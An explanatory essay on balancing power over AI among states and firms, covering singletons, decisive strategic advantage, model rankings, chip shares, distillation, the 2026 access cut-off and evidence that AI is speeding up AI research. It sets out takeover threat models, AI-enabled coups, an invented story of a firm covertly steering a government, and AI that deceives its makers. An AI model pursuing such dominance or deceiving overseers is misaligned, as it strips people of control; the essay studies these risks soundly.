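# Preventing an AI monopoly: the case for balanced power among nations and firms

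## What does it mean to balance power over AI?

In international politics, a balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to impose its will on all the others. Since about 2015, some engineers, philosophers and policy researchers have argued for a similar balance in artificial intelligence. They think the world is safer when several states and companies have frontier models, the most capable AI systems, of roughly equal strength than when one of them is far ahead. Others, who often share the same fears about the technology, think several equal powers would be harder to keep safe than one careful leader or one world authority.

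The powerful still depend on many other people, and the worry is that a group with sole control of the best AI would not. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) points out that power is unequal today but still fairly spread out, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one per cent. Large projects also need many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Any of these workers can refuse, leak or quit. A group with a big enough AI workforce would not have to persuade people to work for it, and if it alone had the best AI, nobody outside could match it.

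### Monopoly, singleton and decisive advantage

A company, state or group has an AI monopoly if it alone controls AI much stronger than anyone else's, whatever its market share. A firm could sell 90% of the world's chatbot subscriptions without having an AI monopoly if three competitors had models just as good. It would have one if its unreleased model could do AI research as well as human scientists while everyone else's still could not.

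A world is unipolar if one actor is far ahead in AI, and multipolar if several independent actors hold AI of comparable strength. Nuclear weapons moved from a unipolar world towards a multipolar one. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and nine states have it now. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (Duettmann, 2025) places at one extreme a single superintelligent system under one global authority, which keeps order through strict surveillance, and at the other a loose network of people and AI agents that cooperate under shared protocols and norms. Many arrangements lie in between. For example, a handful of governments with a national AI project each would fall somewhere in the middle.

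The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most unipolar arrangement a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone adopted it and it enforced itself. A singleton may allow a great deal of variety within it, as a liberal state does, but Bostrom holds that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

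A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and stop them catching up. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct how believers expect AI to produce one. AI takes over AI research, so that better AI builds better AI and even a small lead widens by itself. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It can then shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. This assumes that the leader can keep its own AI under control. Amadori and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares the gap between the leader and its rivals to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. An entry on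 the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

A monopoly concerns who has the technology, and it might bring its holder nothing more than high profits, whereas a singleton is a political order, which nations could in principle create by treaty without anyone having been ahead. Bostrom regards a decisive lead in AI as one plausible route to a singleton, because the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will form eventually, and that it might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off every challenge from within. People debate the matter in advance in large part because a singleton might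 be permanent.

### Who builds, who uses, who controls

The word "concentrated" is also ambiguous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed placing AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed instead of asking whether it will be fast or slow. A concentrated takeoff happens within one organisation in one country, while a distributed takeoff involves many organisations and countries. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that this distinction mattered a lot but found the terms too vague. One person may call AI concentrated because a few firms make the leading models, while another calls it decentralised because a vast number of users decide what the models do, and both may be right.

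Balancing power over AI raises at least three separate questions: who can build a frontier model, who may use one, and who controls that use, meaning who can set its terms and end it. A Brazilian hospital that runs its records through an American model is using frontier AI, but it could not build such a model, and it keeps its access only as long as the supplier and the supplier's government allow.

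Barnett divides the subject slightly differently, into the development of models, the business of hosting them and selling access, and control, by which he means the day-to-day direction of what AI does. In late 2024 he thought development and hosting were becoming more concentrated, while control was still diffuse. He found the diffuse control somewhat reassuring, because AI systems that serve millions of people with different purposes seem less likely to merge into a single agent that pursues one goal and overpowers humanity.

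A reader replied that the three form a chain, because whoever makes or hosts the models can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and probably would. Barnett answered that Amazon lets customers do much as they like with the servers they rent because it depends on their fees, and that a bank holds its clients' money without being free to take it. Both comparisons work only while the supplier needs its customers or fears the courts. A company with a decisive strategic advantage might do neither, so the reader's objection is strongest in the situation that worries advocates of balance. Wide use is therefore compatible with monopoly, and balance has to concern who can build the models and who can switch them off.

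### States, firms, and a government against its own firms

Power over AI can also be balanced or lopsided at different levels, and an invented story in Hadshar's profile illustrates all of them. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are months behind. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government pools all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block Apex's merger with its main rival, which would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. He drops the plan after the council's economic models forecast that blocking the merger would cause a collapse. By 2035 the American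 economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and a few executives steer nearly every important decision.

The story is a stylised illustration, not evidence of what will happen, but it shows how a step towards balance at one level can destroy it at another. Washington merges its laboratories to keep up with other states, which ends competition among American firms, and the surviving firm then outmanoeuvres the government that created the council. Two research notes from the think tank Forethought address balance within countries. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should centralise their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how small groups might use AI to seize a state, and advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent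 providers. Balance among states does not ensure balance within them, because two equally powerful countries could each be run by a handful of people through AI.

### Several equals, or everyone?

Preventing an AI monopoly leaves open how many should hold the technology. The founders of OpenAI, who set up the company as a nonprofit in 2015, made one of the best-documented early arguments for spreading AI, but they moved back and forth between two answers. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through a lawsuit and on the company's blog, begins in May 2015 with Sam Altman writing to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version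 of the future and the one that seemed safest. The same email suggested that five people, including Altman and Musk, decide in unclear cases what use of the technology was good for the world. In April 2016, Musk said that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

OpenAI's launch statement (2015), as it appears on the company's site today, says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute posted on launch day, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the phrase ends with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording as that copy.

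How broadly AI can be shared safely is an open question, and two of OpenAI's founders described different arrangements. Greg Brockman told a magazine's fact checker that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, which is an argument for having several equally capable parties. Altman went further in a launch interview, promising that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. A few equal parties can know who the others are and watch them or bargain with them, but this is impossible when anybody can download the technology. Making a model available to everyone also does not make them equally powerful, since the same published model does far more for someone with a warehouse of computers than for someone with a laptop.

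Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, criticized OpenAI's promise to share AI with everyone within a week of its announcement. He imagined scientists in the 1920s who so fear one country having a monopoly on atomic bombs that they invent a bomb anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. If built slightly wrong, it destroys a hemisphere. They mail the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The parable is a powerful argument against publication, but not against a world of five or six nuclear states. Alexander himself remarks that nuclear weapons have spread as far as North Korea and things are "pretty okay". He also states that his argument assumes AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it and will be very hard to control without long preparation. He grants that if progress is slow and the systems are manageable,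 OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

The same dispute now extends to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists decentralised control as a benefit of such releases and a growing potential for misuse as a risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the original developers cannot control who gets the models or what people do with them. If power is instead shared among a few equals, they may race each other or agree to divide the gains at everyone else's expense.

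OpenAI's founders soon narrowed their promise. When a correspondent sent Musk Alexander's essay in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI's launch statement had referred to distributing AI, but a later mission statement refers to distributing the benefits of AGI widely and evenly. A generous monopolist could keep that later promise. By 2017, Musk's co-founders were worried about how much control he might gain. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which Sutskever and Brockman warned him that the planned structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

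### The case for balance, and two objections

The argument for several holders of comparable strength rests on four premises, each of which could be true or false without the others.

1. An actor that alone holds much stronger AI will be tempted to use its lead against everyone else.
2. Actors of roughly equal strength deter one another from attacking or seizing control.
3. Independent rivals have both the means and the motive to expose one another's abuses.
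4. With several holders, no single failure and no single set of values decides everything.

The temptation premise is mostly a claim about people. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people of broadly similar power influence and depend on one another, which steers them towards the common good. It argues that great power weakens that pressure and attracts those who want power most. The author believes the same holds for organisations. If so, a monopoly is dangerous whoever has it, though a world of rivals is not necessarily any better.

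In that launch interview, Altman argued for deterrence by analogy with human society. Most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, so he reasoned that many AIs should be able to stop the occasional bad actor. The analogy depends on how good the defences are, since societies contain criminals partly because one criminal can do only limited harm before others respond.

Exposing hidden problems in an AI system depends on rivals being both capable and independent. In the Apex story, the technical traces of the company's influence are too subtle for less advanced models to detect, but a competitor of equal strength might have found them. Duettmann makes a related point about AI that deceives its makers, arguing that one organisation will put fewer resources into red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) than a field of competitors would. Independence matters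 because rivals have less reason to report a bad habit they share.

Bostrom himself gives the fullest support for the premise about single failures. He argues that if one state goes bad or stagnates, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and foreign ideas and technology may seep in. None of this can happen when a singleton goes bad, because there is nobody outside it. A good singleton could reduce this danger if it chose to keep different societies alive within itself.

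Duettmann, who writes from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised technology, sets out the dangers on both sides. Against a unipolar world she lists seven:

- a permanent lock-in of values that much of humanity rejects
- institutions that stagnate
- internal contests for power that favour the ruthless
- single points of failure
- greater exposure to deception by AI
- first strikes by rivals who see a takeover coming
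- a historical link between unipolar rule and totalitarianism

Against a multipolar world she lists four:

- the spread of biological and cyber weapons to many hands
- constant instability, as any one actor may attempt a takeover
- traps in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off
- the chance that the United States wastes a lead it could use to secure Enlightenment values

The count of seven to four proves little. She says the two sets are hard to weigh and asks only that people give multipolar futures more attention. Some entries are also weaker than they look. The danger of a first strike comes from someone trying to become dominant while rivals still exist, so it is more an argument against seeking a monopoly than against having one. Evidence for the historical link has to come from rulers who dominated a country or an empire, since nobody has yet ruled the world.

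Two of her multipolar dangers are the main objections to balance. One is that equal rivals will race and fail to coordinate. Bostrom thinks some coordination problems, including arms races, may be unsolvable while there are many independent agencies at the top level. Alexander describes the AI version as a contest between Dr. Good, who tests her system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and therefore wins any fair race. Someone who raises this objection can accept all four premises and still argue that balance makes AI less safe, perhaps by too much to justify it.

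The other objection, that defence may fail once many hold dangerous capabilities, challenges the argument's premises. Deterrence does not work on an attacker who cannot be identified or who does not care about retaliation. And if any one holder could release an engineered pandemic, a single failure would still decide everything, and it could start in more places. Racing can begin with only two holders, but the danger from a reckless or malicious holder grows with each one added. This objection therefore weighs far more heavily against AI for everyone than against a balance among three or four equals.

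## How concentrated is advanced AI, and who can cut off access to it?

At the end of 2026, nobody has an AI monopoly, at least judging by the models that outsiders can test. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell models of almost the same strength. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about three months behind. Computing hardware is distributed far less evenly, and the United States has received about seven times as much as China. All three leading companies also answer to the same government, which briefly cut foreign nationals off from two of the strongest models in June.

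### Three American companies close together

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress. OpenAI closed most or all of the gap in about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts these two models at the top of the index.

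The Intelligence Index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis shows a similar picture. Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The order depends partly on how much computation each model may spend on a task. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting, and that one setting lower the top models tie at 62. On coding, Neon scores 59, while Fable 5.2 scores 58 and costs more than twice as much per task.

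First place also changes hands quickly. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led the Intelligence Index on 23 October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on 28 October, and Fable 5.2 overtook it less than two weeks later. While Carbon led overall, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it did worse on a test of office work than Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Several firms therefore compete at the frontier, and a lead of a few points has lately lasted only weeks.

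### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. It uses a version of Artificial Analysis's scores designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

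These lags are not obviously shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The lag also depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Kimi was 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it, and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Its lag has grown by a day every day since.

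Other methods give longer lags. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for work that a model has not met before.

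A change in the Intelligence Index in October had a similar effect. On 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Opus 5.5, with 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarked that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Four days later Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* says that Chinese open models dropped by tens of per cent overnight because the new version relies heavily on secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. By December Kimi trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level Within* (2026). The new tests may well suit expensive American models, as the Czech newspaper thinks, but the gap between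 scores on public and secret tests suggests that the old ones also overstated the Chinese models' ability.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few can run the best ones. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship from July, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower on the index Mozilla used, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points lower. A government or large company with its own data centre may be only three months behind the frontier, but a school or small clinic that wants to run AI on its own machines is much further behind.

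### Chips and money

The contest looks very different in hardware. Epoch AI has mapped where the world's AI chips have ended up since 2022. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) collects spending figures, including a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Capital spending by big technology firms, 2026 | $764bn | $102bn | 7.5 to 1 |
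| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 |

The spending row compares Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. The investment row exaggerates the difference because it leaves out government funds, through which much Chinese funding passes. Some analysts think Chinese capital spending is growing slightly faster, by more than 80 per cent a year against about 76 per cent for the American firms. At those rates the ratio would hardly change each year, and the gap in dollars would keep widening.

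A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, illustrates the imbalance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Huawei does not publish these numbers, so Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the site's cooling units. It calculated how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips could draw, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. It used the power of the site's substation and backup generators as a check.

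China's Horinger data centre has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, attributes the gap to chips rather than electricity, which China has in plenty. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's for the same power. This explains a factor of 2.5 in the fourteenfold gap, and the American site's larger size explains the remaining factor of five or six. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also grow, and Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

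Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's output of computing power at about a hundredth of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

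Huawei's output is only part of China's compute, because Chinese companies also hold Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the national total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with great uncertainty. Horinger, the largest known site, would be about 3 per cent of that, so judging China by it may mislead. The shares in the table do not have this problem, and the United States' share is still seven times China's.

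### Does distillation explain China's progress?

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, partly explains why China trails by only a few months despite having so much less compute, but people disagree about how much it explains. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that American labs had about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. By the same estimate, distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months.

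In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). An unnamed official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

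In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz has no doubt that Moonshot distilled Claude to build its July model, but he thinks distillation far from fully explains the model's performance. Kimi K3 was the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and he attributes many of its gains to size. He also notes that its provisional score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, whereas a sudden gain from distillation should have put it above the line. This last argument is weak because Chinese labs may have been distilling all along, in which case the trend line already includes the effect.

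The think tank's estimate also has a weakness. If American labs should be 13 months ahead but are only six and a half months ahead, good engineering or extra chips could explain some of the difference. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand, though China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. The evidence better supports calling distillation "one factor among several" than "the main reason", but distillation could still account for several months.

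Even several months would matter a great deal to anyone who wants a balance between the two countries. Distillation works only while outsiders can query the stronger model. If the estimate is right, American companies could roughly double their lead over China by preventing distillation or by keeping their best models to themselves. That would mean the present near-balance depends partly on their willingness to sell to the public.

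### What the scores miss

All these lags are between public models. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in early November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. No public index included that model. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, but only selected users could try it.

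If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that seems three months behind is actually six months behind, unless the rival is also holding back a better model. Nobody outside the companies knows how long these delays are or whether they are growing. Public scores therefore show that no company has revealed a model far ahead of the others, but they cannot rule out an AI monopoly.

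The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in July, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that each month now brings more progress than it used to. A follower can therefore shorten its lag and still be further behind in what its models can do.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in a particular skill. According to Heffernan, American and British testers jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the latest American models in cyber capabilities. A high score doesn't mean that a model can do a job, either. Hong's team at Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard the team expects of an employee.

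### The access episode of 2026

The same companies and government decide who may use the best models, and in 2026 their decisions changed several times within a few months. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, to selected partners. Europe and Japan sought access in May, and the programme then expanded to more than 15 countries.

In June the United States ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the risk of cyberattacks. On its face, the order treated a Japanese engineer the same as a Chinese one. Limits also applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The G7 discussed access for "trusted partners", which implies that some countries would keep access when others lost it. A partial release came on 26 June, and Washington lifted the controls days later. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had reached the market only around 9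 June, so the cut-off lasted less than a month.

Some models remained restricted after the order was lifted. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Since November, anyone with a paid subscription has been able to use Fable 5.2, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 must apply through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it has approved. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. A developer therefore still decides which foreign banks or hospitals may use the strongest tools for finding flaws in their own software.

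### Depending on one supplier state

A customer might sign contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to protect itself against a price rise, a bankruptcy or a dispute with any one of them. This gives it little protection against the US government, which has authority over all three companies. In June, the limits applied to models from two of them. The close race among American companies balances power between firms, but a customer in Brazil or Poland can still lose access to all of them on the same day.

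The order also weakens Barnett's reassuring comparison of AI suppliers with Amazon and banks. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign subscribers in June, but the order overrode them. Governments also freeze bank accounts over banks' objections.

Open-weight models are the obvious protection against being cut off, because nobody can recall weights that a user has already downloaded, and the user can keep running them during a dispute for as long as they have the chips. In June, the best open models were well short of Fable 5, so a foreign company that lost access had to accept something weaker. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, scores higher than Fable 5 did, and Amazon's Ergo roughly matches it. A new ban on a model of Fable 5's general strength would therefore achieve little. Withholding Fable 5 delayed foreign access to that level of capability by about five months,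 perhaps longer in cybersecurity, where Chinese models have lagged further.

Relying on open weights as insurance against a cutoff also means depending on a supplier, because the best ones now come from China. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's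 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The American order stopped foreigners from using certain models, whereas the Chinese draft would let them keep using Chinese models over the internet but control whether the technology itself leaves the country. A state that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep it whatever Beijing decides, but it cannot be sure of getting the next version, and without newer versions it falls further behind the frontier. Even a light licensing rule would give the Chinese government a say in whether the world's best free models continue to be released. Countries without frontier models of their own can respond in several ways, from buying chips to building models together.

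The June episode showed that a government can quickly cut off access to advanced AI. It did not show that the United States will use AI to coerce its allies. The order was brief, and its stated reason had nothing to do with trade or diplomacy and was plausible for models so good at finding flaws in software. The episode also did not show how much harm a long cut-off would do. A firm that loses the newest model for a few weeks can go back to an older one, but a firm that has spent years building its operations around AI might not be able to run them without it.

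Having more suppliers can also make it harder to delay the release of a dangerous model. Suppose that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 really had been too dangerous to release widely until software companies had repaired the worst flaws. A single order could delay them if only one state supplied such models, but if four independent states sold equally strong ones, any of the four could make the delay pointless. A customer would see that as security of supply, while someone responsible for defending a power grid might see it as losing the only available way to gain time for repairs.

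## Could a lead of a few months become lasting dominance?

A lead of a few months could become lasting dominance only if AI sped up AI research so much that a few months made an enormous difference in ability. The leader would also have to use those months to stop its rivals from catching up, or to gain something they could not copy later. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, perhaps by a factor of two, but no public evidence yet that any leader is pulling away permanently.

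### How a delay turns into a gap

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The gap between their models is always whatever the leader gained in the last three months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that gap is 3.5 points. At ten times that pace, it would be 35 points, as much as the field now gains in two and a half years.

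This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the follower stays exactly three months behind and goes through the same acceleration, and that points on the index remain meaningful at scores so far above those of today's models.

The extra speed would come from a feedback loop, which Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). A company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. If a follower's loop starts three months later, it spends those months working at the old speed, and by the time its loop starts, the leader is moving faster again. The follower's models fall further behind in what they can do, even though it takes the same steps as the leader.

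A very strong version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far better than humans. They also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. So far this prediction looks wrong for public models, since different companies keep taking the lead.

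Acceleration alone creates only a temporary gap, however large. If the leader's progress levels off, a follower three months behind catches up three months later. For the gap to last, either the follower's delay has to grow or the leader has to do something irreversible while it is ahead.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its report of 5 November, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that about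 80 per cent of the speed-up came from using AI, but considered that figure very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the whole frontier doubled its pace, a three-month lead would be worth about 7 points instead of 3.5.

There are several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and developers may improve their models fastest on those. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason before answering, and did not find it on one of its four measures, possibly because developers had not trained for that kind of task. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

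The acceleration is also much clearer in unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos. Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

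In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

OpenAI gives AI less credit for speeding up its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how badly the company's base models predict unseen text. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki still thinks AI could bring many basic advances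 in quick succession as soon as 2027. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the error. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set was small.

AI working without people had achieved much less by the middle of the year. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on that by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. Each 1 per cent improvement made by people had taken roughly $2,500 of labour. Both models are now well out of date, so the result may be too.

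Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from this autumn's evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so the forecast is not independent of findings like METR's.

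Even if Anthropic's progress had certainly doubled in speed, that would not mean it was pulling ahead of its rivals. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up just as much, the companies remain the same number of months apart, though each month represents more progress. Their public models were nearly tied in November, which fits that reading. But METR also saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had used, and no outsider has made the same comparison at OpenAI or Google.

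### Depending on the leader for protection

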